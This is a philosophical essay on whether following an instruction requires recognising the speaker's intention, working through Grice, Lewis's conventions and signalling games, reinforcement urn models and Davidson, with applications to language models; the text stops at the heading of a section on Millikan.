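# Understanding instructions without recovering intentions: convention, function, perception and use, in people and in language models

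## What counts as understanding an instruction

An instruction is a spoken or written utterance by which one person tells or asks another to do something. Philosophers of language disagree about what it takes to understand one. On a widely held view, which grew out of Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957), a hearer understands an utterance by recognising what the speaker intends by it. Other philosophers explain understanding by convention, by the functions of words and sentence forms, by something like perception, or by training in a shared practice. On these accounts, a hearer can often understand without considering the speaker's intentions. The dispute began with human speakers and hearers, but it now bears on language models too, because they carry out requests in ordinary English and nobody has settled whether they work out what their users intend.

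Suppose a user with several hundred files tells an assistant, who could be a colleague or a program, "Archive the old drafts before the meeting." The *sentence meaning* is what the words mean in English, whoever uses them. Here, it is that the addressee is to put some old drafts into an archive before some meeting. It doesn't specify which drafts, how old a draft must be, or which meeting. The *speaker meaning* is what this user means on this occasion, perhaps that the assistant should move last month's budget drafts into the archive folder by three o'clock.

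In *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, Neale distinguishes what a sentence means, what a speaker says in uttering it, and what the speaker means. The last two can differ. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a diner asks "Can you pass the salt?" and means that the hearer should pass it. Our user could likewise type "The meeting is at three and the old drafts are still in the folder", which contains no imperative, and mean the same instruction.

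The user wants the drafts archived so that nobody at the meeting opens the wrong budget. This is the user's *further goal*, and Grice excludes such goals from what a speaker means. If a speaker intends an utterance to have one effect, and intends that effect to bring about another, only the first, "primary" intention bears on meaning. Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, makes a similar distinction using the example "buy me a drink". The speaker intends the hearer to form an intention to buy the drink, as a means to getting one. So an assistant can fully understand the instruction without knowing why the user wants the drafts archived, though it might not carry the instruction out well.

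*Comprehension* is grasping what an instruction says to do, and *compliance* is doing it. A colleague can understand the request and refuse. Compliance can also happen without comprehension. If a clean-up script moves exactly those files at two o'clock every day, the drafts end up where the user wanted them, but the script has understood nothing. In *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Jacob finds a version of this distinction at the base of the whole Gricean tradition. On this view, a hearer first understands an utterance and then, in a separate process, accepts it. Accepting a request means acquiring a desire to act. Jacob reports an argument by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber that hearers would keep the two processes separate because their interests differ from speakers', and a hearer who accepted whatever they understood would be easy to deceive. Sperber's argument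 concerns assertions, but it extends fairly easily to requests. If one of the old drafts contained the line "Delete every file in this folder", a competent assistant would understand the line and leave the files alone.

Jacob adds that this separation presupposes that understanding is *mindreading*, that is, representing another's beliefs, desires or intentions. That seems too strong. It follows if "understanding" already means recognising an intention, but we can distinguish understanding an order from obeying it before deciding what understanding consists in. A student who reads our sentence in an English textbook knows what would count as doing what it says, although nobody is asking for anything.

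### Grice's analysis, applied to a request

Grice starts from two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake, and words have meaning in this second way. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson had tried to explain this sort of meaning by conditioning. Roughly, he held that a sign means the attitude that it tends to produce in hearers and that tends to make speakers use it, once both have learned its use. Grice replies that many people have learned to expect a dance when they see somebody put on a tail coat, but putting on a tail coat does not mean that there will be a dance in the way that the rings mean that the bus is full. The account becomes circular if the theorist adds that the learning must come from the sign's use in communication. It also leaves out what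 a particular speaker means on a particular occasion. Any attempt to explain understanding by training has to answer these objections.

Grice turns to intentions instead. In the later formulation that Harris quotes, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend three things. For the archiving request, the user intends:

1. that the assistant produce a certain response, here archiving the old drafts;
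2. that the assistant recognise that the user intends this response;
3. that the assistant produce the response on the basis of that recognition.

A user who intends all this has a *communicative intention*, an intention to affect a hearer partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention.

Grice derives the clauses from cases. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene to make the detective suspect that man satisfies the first clause, but he means nothing by it because he does not intend the detective to recognize his intention. The third clause comes from cases like this one: I want a greedy man to leave my room, so I throw a pound note out of the window. He goes, but I meant nothing by throwing it, because I did not intend his recognition of my purpose to help get him out. If I had pointed to the door, I would have meant something. The same difference separates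 a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way from one who stops it by waving. A user could also get the drafts archived by filling the shared disk until a colleague had to clear some space, but that would not be a request.

Grice adds a condition that people quote less often, which is that recognising the speaker's intention must give the hearer a *reason* to respond. The response must also be the sort of thing a hearer controls. Suppose somebody blushes whenever they recognise from a special grunt that the speaker wants them to blush. Grice denies that the grunt means anything, because the recognition merely causes the blush. A lamp with a voice switch falls even further short of the condition, since it recognises no intention at all.

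Intentionalists, who hold that meaning or understanding depends on communicative intentions, disagree about what the response in the first clause is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Grice to mean the action itself, while Jacob speaks of a desire to act and Harris of an intention to act. On Jacob's and Harris's versions, the user gets the intended response once the assistant forms that desire or intention, even if a power cut then stops the archiving.

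The hearer's part is the recognition described in the second clause, which makes comprehension a form of mindreading. Harris calls it "an advanced form" because the hearer infers the intention as the best explanation of why the speaker produced this utterance, given whatever else the hearer knows. Decoding the words is never enough. On Harris's account, when somebody says "he lives in Montana", a specialised language system yields only that some male lives in Montana, and the hearer has to use mindreading to work out who he is and whether the speaker is being literal. For our sentence, the language system would presumably yield an intention to archive some drafts or other, and the hearer would have to use mindreading to work out which drafts.

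Recognizing a speaker's intention need not involve conscious guesswork. Grice disclaims any wish to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". We assume speakers intend what their words normally convey unless we have good reason to think otherwise. When the words are ambiguous, we use the context. For example, we understand that a man calling for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump.

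The theory of understanding that people draw from the analysis also goes beyond it. The three clauses are about speakers. They state what the user must intend, and they mention the assistant's recognition only as something the user intends. A claim about hearers needs a further premise, that a hearer understands only if that intention succeeds. Most Griceans add this premise, and it is a natural one, but somebody could accept all three clauses and still hold that hearers regularly understand by some other route. The user would then have intended a recognition that never took place. Grice would say that the user's intentions had not been properly fulfilled, but the user might not notice, because the drafts would still have been archived.

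### Three questions about one instruction

This gap is one instance of a wider confusion among three questions: what determines the meaning of an instruction, what a hearer must do to understand it, and what determines whether someone has carried it out correctly. Intentions may be the answer to one question and irrelevant to another.

What gives words their meaning is a separate question from what the audience must do to understand them, but the two are easy to confuse. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a claim about each in the same stretch of argument. It maintains that communicative intentions determine which conventions govern an expression on a given occasion, and that communication succeeds only if the audience understands what the speaker intends to communicate. Grice's own position depends on the distinction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia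 of Philosophy, he holds that the speaker's intention constitutes what the speaker means, while the established meaning of the sentence is evidence that helps the hearer find out what that is.

In *Ways of Using Words*, Viebahn defends an intentionalism that is only about what fixes meaning. On this view, the speaker's intentions fix what context-sensitive words, including gradable adjectives like "old", contribute on a given use. How old a draft must be to count as "old" therefore depends on what the user intends, but nothing follows about how the assistant finds out. If the user keeps superseded versions in a folder called "old", an assistant that goes by folder names will pick the right files every time and need not represent anything in the user's mind. Similarly, a vending machine identifies coins by weight and size, even though people's attitudes give the coins their value.

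One can also combine the views the other way round. Suppose convention alone fixes what the sentence means, but the line is bad and the assistant hears only "archive the old" and "meeting". The assistant may well have to work out which sentence the user said by considering what this user is likely to want.

Whether an assistant carries out an instruction correctly is a further question. Suppose the user says that all the old drafts should go, and means all of them, but has forgotten that the chair plans to show one at the meeting. Archiving every draft follows the user's words and meaning but spoils the meeting, while keeping that one back serves the user's further goal but departs from the instruction. Which action counts as doing what the user asked depends on the *standard of compliance*, which a theory of meaning does not supply. Someone who thinks that convention fixes meaning may still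 judge assistants by their users' goals, and a Gricean may still want instructions followed literally. People who work on intent alignment, which aims to make AI systems try to do what their users or operators want, face the same choice of standard.

### The argument for intention recovery

Put together, the Gricean view of hearers and an ordinary assumption about instructions yield a short argument:

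1. Following an instruction requires understanding it.
2. Understanding an instruction requires recovering the speaker's communicative intention.
3. So whatever follows instructions recovers communicative intentions.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise seems hard to reject as long as "following" an instruction means more than complying with it. Following an instruction means acting because of it, and acting differently if it had been different. The clean-up script did what the user wanted, but it would have done the same thing whatever the user had typed.

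However, computers running code meet that description. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define the meaning of natural language as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents speakers can use them to evoke, with "Open the window!" among their examples. They define understanding as retrieving the intent from the expression, so their definition already includes premise (2). But they take the meaning of a program in Java to be a function from inputs to outputs, and remark that the difference between standing meaning and speaker meaning matters less there. If our user had typed a command that moves every file in a folder, the machine would have executed it without any hypothesis about the user. Either the machine understood the command, and understanding does not always require recovering an intention, or it followed the command without understanding it, and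 premise (1) is false for some systems. A defender can answer that commands in code are not really instructions, or restrict the argument to natural language, where the words leave much more unspecified. The restriction seems the better reply, and it makes the argument depend mostly on premise (2).

Researchers on language models often take that premise for granted. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) holds that when speaker A makes a request of B, B can consider what to do only after working out A's intended meaning. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) try to measure whether models understand intent. They point out that a good answer does not show that a model inferred the user's intent, because familiar wording may have been enough to produce it. By their definition, a model understands intent if it gives the same distribution of responses to all prompts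 that express one intent, and different distributions when the intent differs. They translated requests through a series of languages and back into English to get prompts that differed only in phrasing. Across five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, differences in intent typically explained a greater share of the variation in the larger models' answers, though the gains were uneven and often modest.

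Consistency of this kind is useful, but premise (2) requires more. A system that knew the conventions of English but nothing about speakers would also treat "Archive the old drafts" and "Put the outdated drafts in the archive" alike. The definition also assigns each prompt a single intent, so it cannot account for two users who type the same words but mean different files, which is where speaker meaning differs from sentence meaning.

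Premise (2) also has a weaker and a stronger reading. Harris defends it as an empirical hypothesis about the mechanisms in human minds, and warns against searching for conditions that every possible language user must satisfy. Read that way, it supports the conclusion that *people* who follow instructions recover intentions. The argument applies to "whatever follows instructions" only if the premise holds for any hearer, human or not, and evidence about human psychology cannot establish that by itself.

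Those who reject premise (2) replace intention recovery with something else. One proposal, drawing on David Lewis's work, is that a hearer need only take part in a *convention*, an arbitrary regularity that persists because people have followed it before. Ruth Millikan explains linguistic forms by their *function*. On her account, speakers keep producing imperatives because hearers comply often enough, and a hearer can comply without asking what the speaker had in mind. Millikan also holds, as Jacob reports, that understanding speech is a direct *perception* of whatever the speech is about, which does not go through the speaker's mind. Another proposal, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that *trained use* is enough, so that someone brought up in a practice of giving and obeying orders hears the order and acts. All four proposals still need to explain how an assistant gets from the words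 "the old drafts" to these particular files.

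## Convention: how signals can direct action, and how much mind they need

Most people would agree that "archive" means what it does by convention, and that another word would have served as well. Some twentieth-century philosophers doubted that this explains anything, because conventions look like agreements, and people need a language to reach an agreement. Bertrand Russell thought we could hardly imagine a parliament of speechless elders agreeing to call a cow a cow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. W. V. Quine and Morton White concluded that our use of language is regular, and that talk of conventions adds nothing. Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) replies that people can share a convention without ever having agreed on it, because a convention is a solution to a *coordination problem*.

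In a coordination problem, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, their interests largely coincide, and they could succeed in more than one way. When a phone call drops, one person should ring back while the other waits, and it hardly matters who does which. Two people rowing a boat need the same rhythm, but many rhythms would do. Each solution is an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which nobody could have done better by changing only their own. Lewis treats communication as a coordination problem.

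### The sexton's lanterns

His model is the *signalling game*, in which a sender observes a situation and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. Its famous example comes from the American Revolution. Paul Revere has to organise the defence against the British troops, but only the sexton of Boston's Old North Church can see whether they are coming by land or by sea. The sexton can hang one or two lanterns in the belfry. He needs a plan that pairs what he sees with a number of lanterns, and Revere needs a plan that pairs the number of lanterns with a defence. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) point out in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that the model describes two kinds of behaviour, making a sign and interpreting it.

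The table gives each man's payoff for every pair of plans, assuming that land and sea are equally likely and that both men get 1 for the right defence and 0 for the wrong one.

| Sexton's plan | Revere: land defence on one lantern, sea defence on two | Revere: sea defence on one, land defence on two | Revere: always land defence | Revere: always sea defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by sea | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
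| Two if by land, one if by sea | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two cells contain a 1. In the first, the men use the familiar code, and in the second they use its mirror image, which works equally well. Lewis calls each of these pairs of plans a signalling system. Staudacher (2010) gives the general definition in *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*. Let *F* assign to each state *t* the act both parties want in it, and let σ be the sender's plan and ρ the receiver's. The pair is a signalling system if both plans are one-to-one and ρ(σ(*t*)) = *F*(*t*) for every state *t*. Nothing about lanterns or the British favours either system, so each man has to rely on what he expects the other to do.

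The four cells at the bottom right are also equilibria. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always defends the coast, they are right half the time, by luck. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because if the sexton started to signal, Revere would ignore the signals. These equilibria will matter once the players have no expectations to help them.

The real Revere explained the code to the sexton in English, so the story alone doesn't answer Russell. Staudacher therefore adds a case without instructions. Two friends want one of them to be dressed for the weather, and the other hears the forecast. Over time, they develop a habit in which the friend who hears the forecast shows a green card for rain and a red card for sun, and the other wears a raincoat for green and sunglasses for red. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, describe how such a habit can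 begin. The first time, people do whatever occurs to them, and sometimes their choices match because the same option stands out to both. That success serves as a precedent, and after enough of them, people firmly expect each other to act the same way again.

### What turns a regularity into a convention

A signalling system is only a pair of plans. For it to be a convention, people have to follow it in a particular way. The definition in Lewis's 1969 book concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population in a situation that keeps recurring. R is a convention if:

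1. almost everyone conforms to R;
2. almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform to R;
3. almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform to R, provided that almost everyone else does;
5. there is an alternative regularity, incompatible with R, to which almost everyone would prefer any one more person to conform if almost everyone else conformed to that one;
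6. all of this is common knowledge in the population.

The first clause requires a regularity. The second and fourth explain why it lasts, since people who expect others to conform, and who want their own actions to fit, have a reason to conform too. The third makes the situation one of coordination rather than conflict. The fifth requires the regularity to be arbitrary, which is why eating is not a convention even though everybody eats. *Common knowledge*, in the sixth clause, means roughly that everyone has reason to believe the first five, has reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe them, and so on.

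In *Languages and Language* (1975), Lewis revised this definition so that a convention could be a regularity in belief as well as in action. He replaced the third clause with a requirement that each person's belief that others conform give that person a good reason to conform. He also allowed the common knowledge to be merely potential, something people would arrive at if they thought hard enough. An office worker can therefore archive a file without first reasoning about what others believe about each other's beliefs. Staudacher notes, however, that Lewis lets habit replace such reasoning only while the habit remains under rational control, so that people would drop it if it stopped serving their ends. Others have kept less of Lewis's account. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) treats the equilibria of a coordination game as the core of his idea and counts common knowledge among its "bells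 and whistles".

A whole language needs more than a list of signals. Lewis treats a language L as a function that pairs sentences with the conditions under which they are true. A population uses L if it has a convention of *truthfulness and trust* in L. Speakers are truthful if they "try never to utter any sentences" that are not true in L (1975 wording, quoted in *Lewis on languages and language*, 2009). The word "try" allows for honest mistakes. Hearers are trusting if they expect speakers to be truthful.

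Lewis's 1969 book required only truthfulness. He later added trust, partly because it seemed odd for a convention of language to coordinate speakers with one another and leave out hearers. Schwarz replies in *Language Use Without Trust* that a convention of truthfulness already involves hearers, because its second clause includes an expectation that others are truthful. That seems right for statements, but it is less clear that it covers commands, where the hearer has to do something, and Schwarz himself restricts the point to indicative sentences.

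### Telling and ordering

Lewis extends the scheme to commands by giving each sentence two components, a mood and a condition. In Staudacher's presentation, the mood is a code number, 0 for indicative and 1 for imperative. "The old drafts are in the archive" gets 0 and the condition that the old drafts are in the archive. "Archive the old drafts" gets 1 and the condition that the addressee archives them. A sentence in either mood is satisfied if its condition holds. Lewis treats questions as a kind of imperative, roughly a request to be told something.

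The speaker's and hearer's tasks depend on the mood of the sentence. With an indicative, the speaker picks a sentence that is satisfied, and the hearer does whatever seems best, assuming the speaker has succeeded. With an imperative, only the hearer can satisfy the sentence, so the speaker has to pick the one that it would be best to have satisfied, and the hearer satisfies it. This description of their tasks does not refer to anything the speaker intends on the occasion.

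It does assume that the hearer wants to cooperate. When interests conflict, as Lepore and Stone observe, a receiver may do best to ignore a signal that the sender loses nothing by sending, though people who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain signalling by punishing abuse. An employee who archives files on request presumably has an ongoing reason of this kind to cooperate, even if they have no interest in the drafts.

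Lewis's test for whether a signal is indicative or imperative, as Staudacher reports it, looks at deliberation. If receivers think about what to do after getting the signal, that is evidence that it is indicative, and if they simply react, it is imperative. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* reports a version that also considers the sender. A signal is imperative if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver must not, indicative if it is the other way round, and neutral if both descriptions fit. So a doctor who works out the treatment and tells the patient what to take sends an imperative, whereas someone with information that would help a friend decide should just supply it, using an indicative.

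The same paper applies the test to animals. Vervet monkeys that hear the alarm call for snakes stand up and look around, and still have to decide what to do, so the call resembles an indicative. The leopard call, by contrast, sends them straight up a tree. In the Taï forest, when a chimpanzee called Brutus drummed twice on one tree, his group rested for about an hour, and it is hard to describe the drumming as a report about anything.

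The test still seems weak as an account of the ordinary distinction. Somebody who hears "Archive the old drafts" may deliberate for a while about which drafts are old, and somebody who hears "Fire!" may run without thinking. How much thought a sentence calls for depends on the situation and the hearer, while its mood stays the same.

The simple game doesn't even contain what the test needs. Lepore and Stone object that one lantern could mean that the British are coming by land, or instruct people to prepare the land defences, or both. The table would be the same in each case. Their everyday example is "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!" People say either when there is a bug on the hearer's back, and either should lead the hearer to swat it, yet the two differ in meaning.

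Lewis's answer, as they report it, is that a natural language is more than a list of signals. The meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts, and those parts occur in thousands of other sentences. Rules that cover all of these sentences will give the two sentences about the bug different meanings. This seems a good answer for English, but it doesn't apply to the lanterns, which have no parts. If none of a system's signals have parts, there may be no fact about whether they are orders or reports, though this hardly matters for organising a defence.

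### Is Lewis an anti-intentionalist?

Lewis describes the sexton and Revere without mentioning what either man means, and remarks that "nothing important seems to have been left unsaid". The meanings of the lanterns follow from the two men's plans, preferences and expectations. This need not be a rejection of Grice, since Lewis himself argued that conventional signalling is normally a case of speaker meaning as Grice defined it. The account also relies on mental states, including expectations about other people and the beliefs about beliefs that common knowledge involves.

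The argument starts from the reasoning that would justify sending a signal. Suppose an office has a convention for "archive", and a user who wants the drafts archived knows that the assistant is party to it. The user therefore sends the message intending that the assistant archive the drafts, which corresponds to Grice's first clause. The user also expects the assistant to see that the user wants this and that the user expects the message to achieve it. For Lewis, this amounts to expecting the assistant to recognise the intention. Finally, the user expects that recognition to help bring about the archiving. All three of Grice's clauses seem to follow from the convention.

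Staudacher finds several gaps. Lewis replaces Grice's clauses with his own versions without showing that they are equivalent. He also equates intending something with wanting and expecting it, but a man who leaves for work at six may expect his noisy car to wake a lazy neighbour, and rather like the idea, without intending it. And the second clause needs premises that are missing from the definition of convention: that the user reasons well, expects the assistant to be rational, and expects the assistant to think the same of the user. These premises are true of most people, so the conclusion may well hold for most human signalling, but it doesn't follow from convention alone.

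Even if we grant that people who use a convention normally intend, and expect, to be recognised as intending something, this is a claim about the sender. Lepore and Stone add that the receiver depends on that recognition, since a receiver who took the sender to be following a different regularity would respond differently. That is true, but it requires only that the receiver know which regularity is in force. When Revere sees two lanterns, he needs to know the code. He would need to think about the sexton's intentions that night only if something suggested that the sexton had departed from it.

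Lewis's account of what fixes sentence meaning is anti-intentionalist in one respect, because it treats communicative intentions as a by-product of convention rather than part of it. It still requires hearers to do some mindreading, since a party to a convention has beliefs about what others believe and prefer. But this mindreading is general, and people can do most of it in advance. It concerns how people in a community use a word, whereas Grice's hearer has to work out what a particular speaker intends on a particular occasion.

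Lewis describes a kind of command whose hearers are not party to the convention. Riders call "gee!" and "haw!" to turn their horses, and different riders have to use the same calls or the horses will get confused. The convention is among the riders, who coordinate with one another, while the horses only learn to respond to the calls. Staudacher mentions this case in passing, but it is important for instructions because it is a convention of commanding that doesn't require the addressees to have beliefs about anyone's beliefs.

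Tyler Burge, in *On Knowledge and Convention* (1975), argued that human speakers can also manage with less knowledge. In his example, as described in Speaks (2008), *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, people who have never met speakers of another language believe that God gave them theirs directly and that no other language is possible. Their words surely have meaning, but they don't have the knowledge that the fifth and sixth clauses together require, namely that there is an alternative to what they do. Allowing the knowledge to be merely potential doesn't obviously help, since they might keep their religious belief even if they thought harder about it.

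The example shows that people can follow a convention without knowing that it is one. On Burge's view, a practice is arbitrary because of its actual history, which the participants may have wrong. But the isolated villagers still expect each other to speak truthfully and still have reasons to go along, so Speaks would drop only the clause about alternatives. We need a different argument to drop the other expectations. Ruth Millikan's rival notion of convention provides one, since it requires only that people reproduce a pattern because of precedent.

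Galen Strawson's thought experiment describes a community that has a language but no communicative intentions. If such a community is possible, sentences can have meanings where nobody means anything in Grice's sense, and Lewis's argument could show at most that conventions and communicative intentions usually go together. A Gricean will answer that these people have at best something that resembles a language. This is hard to settle by asking what we would call a language. A case in which we can check every step of the mechanism would help, and the signalling game provides one because it can run without any minds.

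### Taking the minds out

Evolutionary models replace rational choice with reproduction. Each individual has a fixed plan for sending and receiving signals, and plans with above-average payoffs become more common. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* reports that with two equally likely states, a population evolving this way will almost surely end up with a signalling system. The equations require no assumptions about what the individuals know. But these plans are innate, whereas a hearer of instructions has to learn. In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms describes a learning process that is hardly more demanding.

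Suppose a sender can see which of two acts a file needs, archiving or deleting, and can show a red light or a blue one. The sender has an urn for each situation, and each urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. The receiver has an urn for each light, and each of these starts with one ball marked "archive" and one marked "delete". On every trial, the file is equally likely to need archiving or deleting. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that situation and shows the light of the same colour. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that light and does what it says. Both then put their balls back, and each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn only if the act was right.

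On the first trial the receiver is equally likely to do either thing whatever the light, so the probability of success is 1/2. Suppose this trial succeeds: the file needed archiving, the light was red and the receiver archived. The sender's urn for archiving now has two red balls and one blue, and the receiver's urn for red has two "archive" balls and one "delete". The other two urns haven't changed. On the next trial:

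- If the file needs archiving, red followed by archiving has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and blue followed by archiving has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which makes 11/18.
- If the file needs deleting, red followed by deleting has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and blue followed by deleting has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which makes 5/12.
- Overall, the probability of success is 1/2 × 11/18 + 1/2 × 5/12 = 37/72, or about 0.514.

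The gain is tiny, and the pair has got worse at deleting, because the sender may still show red for deleting and the receiver is now more likely to respond to red by archiving. A second success can help or hurt, depending on which kind it is.

| Second trial, if it succeeds | Probability on that trial | Probability of success on the trial after it |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving needed, red light | 16/72 | 17/32, about 0.531 |
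| Deleting needed, blue light | 9/72 | 5/9, about 0.556 |
| Archiving needed, blue light | 6/72 | 1/2 |
| Deleting needed, red light | 6/72 | 1/2 |

In the last two rows, the new success conflicts with the first, because one light now goes with both acts or both lights go with one act. The pair is then no closer to a code than when it began. But the first two rows together are about twice as likely as the last two, so the process gradually moves towards a code, and whichever code gets ahead tends to stay ahead.

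*Learning to Signal* (Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov, 2009) proved that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, the urns converge to a signalling system with probability one. Because the urns start out symmetrical, the two codes are equally likely. The theorem sets no limit on how long a given pair may take, but it rules out the permanent muddle at the bottom right of the lantern table.

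That guarantee disappears when the game changes slightly. If nine files in ten need archiving, a receiver who always archives is right nine times in ten whatever the light shows. Attending to the light would add little, so learning can settle there. With three states, learners can also get stuck. The sender may use one signal for two of the states and either of the other two signals for the third. The receiver then always gets the third state right, and one of the other two. If the states are equally likely, the pair succeeds two times in three, and neither can improve alone. In simulations, most but not all three-state pairs avoid getting stuck this way. The evolutionary model has the same weak points, though mutations may eventually free a stuck population.

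People in laboratories behave rather similarly. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor, Rubin and Huttegger (2018) had small groups play signalling games without an agreed code. The groups quickly developed one when there were two equally likely states. They were less likely to arrive at signals with a clear meaning when there were more states, or when the states weren't equally likely. The players may have guessed what their partners were thinking, so the experiment can't show that mindreading plays no role in people. The evidence that signals can work without mindreading comes from the urns, because we know everything that happens in them and no ball stands for anything the sender believes or wants.

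Once the urns have converged, the receiver archives because the light is red, and would have deleted if the light had been blue. Unlike the clean-up script, the receiver follows the signal and doesn't just happen to comply with it. So a signal can direct action without anyone recovering an intention, even when neither party has one.

The urn model also answers Grice's tail-coat objection to explaining meaning by conditioning. In the model, both sender and receiver learn. The sender comes to show red *because* red has led the receiver to archive, whereas a man puts on a tail coat because he is going to a dance, whatever onlookers may conclude. We can state this difference without appealing to communication, so the account isn't circular in the way Grice feared. His other objection stands, because the model has no way to define what a sender means on a particular occasion, as distinct from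 what the light means.

The urn receiver also cannot grasp what red calls for without doing it, so comprehension and compliance are the same event. Lewis's original game has this feature too, since the receiver's response is an action. Staudacher points out that this causes trouble even for statements, because people don't all respond to "It's raining" in the same way. They may stay at home, take a raincoat, or remember the last time they got soaked. He suggests that the uniform response is understanding, which he describes as coming to believe that the sender has a certain communicative intention. Their actions can then vary with their interests, so a manipulative speaker and a wary hearer can share a convention.

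The suggestion solves the problem by again requiring the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention, as Grice did. But the uniform response to an instruction could instead be a grasp of what would satisfy it, which here is that the drafts be in the archive. That thought is about the drafts and need not include one about the user. A hearer could have it and still decline to act. The urns don't show how anything comes to have such thoughts, but they give no reason to think the thoughts must be about the sender.

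### Sentences nobody has used

The urn receiver has no urn for a new signal, such as a green light. But an English speaker knows at once what to do on hearing "Archive every draft that the treasurer's cousin has annotated in green", although probably nobody has said this before. Any account that derives meaning from past use has to explain how people understand new sentences like this one.

In *Meaning Without Use*, Lewis (1992) describes a sharp form of this difficulty for his own theory, which he credits to Stephen Schiffer. People use only a tiny part of any language. Almost all of the infinitely many sentences of English, for example, are more than a million words long. Another language, L2, could agree with our actual language, L1, on every sentence we ever use but assign absurd meanings to the rest. Since nobody utters the rest, nobody utters them falsely in either language. We are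 therefore truthful and trusting in both, and the convention doesn't settle which of them we speak.

Lewis had first tried to rescue the theory by redefining trust in terms of probability. A hearer trusts a language L with respect to a sentence if the hearer thinks somebody is more likely to utter it if it is true in L than if it is false. Both probabilities may be tiny and still differ. John Hawthorne objected that for the longest sentences they are exactly zero. Lewis disagrees because a million-word sentence is even less likely than a thousand-word one, so they can't both have probability zero. But he gives up the rescue anyway, for a better reason. If we heard somebody utter an extremely long sentence, full of clauses within clauses, we would think they were filibustering, trying to win a bet, or raving. Whether the sentence was true would have almost no effect on how likely somebody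 was to utter it. The two probabilities are therefore about equal, so we don't trust any language with respect to such sentences.

Lewis's new solution is extrapolation. The sentences we actually use get their meanings from that use. Those meanings determine the rules of grammar, and the rules determine the meanings of all the other sentences. But many different sets of rules fit the sentences we use equally well, a worry familiar from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. For example, we could add to any normal grammar of English a rule that every expression with more than forty occurrences of the word "cabbage" means that God is great. Both grammars would fit all ordinary conversation. Lewis replies that the second grammar is "bent" and the first "straight", that we can easily see the difference, and that extrapolating just *means* going on by straight rules. He admits he has no guarantee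 that all straight grammars that fit our use will agree everywhere, but he isn't worried, given how large and varied the part of the language we use is. However, he can't then explain straightness as what our language can express briefly, because he has already relied on straightness to say what our language is.

The rules can also settle the meaning of sentences that we do use. In a community of devout believers, people would say "Max likes cookies" in the same circumstances whether it meant that Max likes cookies or that God knows that Max likes cookies, so use alone can't settle which it means. The rules favor the first meaning because the sentence has words for Max, liking and cookies but none for God. Lewis offered the same remedy for "Swat the bug!", and it is most convincing in small cases like this one.

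Lewis sets imperatives aside for simplicity, but his solution should carry over to them, since "annotated", "treasurer" and the imperative form all occur in plenty of sentences that people do use. The solution explains what the new instruction means but not how a hearer works this out, as Lewis acknowledges. Schiffer asked what would happen if the grammar in our brains were a bent one, which departed from the straight one somewhere beyond the sentences we use. Lewis answers that the straight rules would still give the right meanings, because otherwise every question about grammar would be risky speculation about the workings of the brain. On that view, convention and extrapolation determine what counts as understanding an instruction correctly, and what a hearer needs internally to understand it is a question for psychology. The hearer will need something much richer than a set of urns, but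 nothing in Lewis's solution suggests that the additional machinery must represent the speaker.

A changing context is harder to handle. Lewis's framework can make a sentence's condition depend on the situation in which it is uttered, so that "I am here" is satisfied if the speaker is wherever the speaker is. Such a rule works for "I" and perhaps for "here". For "the old drafts", it would have to specify which feature of the situation picks out the drafts. When two folders contain old drafts, it isn't obvious that any feature does so apart from what the user has in mind.

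Donald Davidson thought that conventions fail even earlier, at the words themselves. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) he discusses speakers who use the wrong word and are understood anyway. The title comes from a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* who means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Similarly, if a user types "Achieve the old drafts", a sensible assistant will archive them, although no convention links "achieve" to archiving. Davidson concluded that communication doesn't need shared conventions of meaning, because a hearer can always work out a theory of how this speaker is using words on this occasion. Josh Armstrong, in *The Problem of Lexical Innovation* (2016), answers that conventions are more flexible than Davidson assumed. Speakers can extend or shift them mid-conversation, and speaker and hearer then share the new use.

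Armstrong's answer seems right about what happens after the first message. If the user keeps typing "achieve" for "archive", the user and the assistant will soon share a small convention. But the assistant had to understand the first message before that convention existed. Lepore and Stone make a similar point about improvised meanings in general, which depend on something other than an established regularity. Davidson's cases don't show that understanding such meanings requires a theory of the speaker. A spelling corrector with data on which words usually come before "the old drafts" would also change "achieve" to "archive".

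## Millikan: instructions as tools with functions

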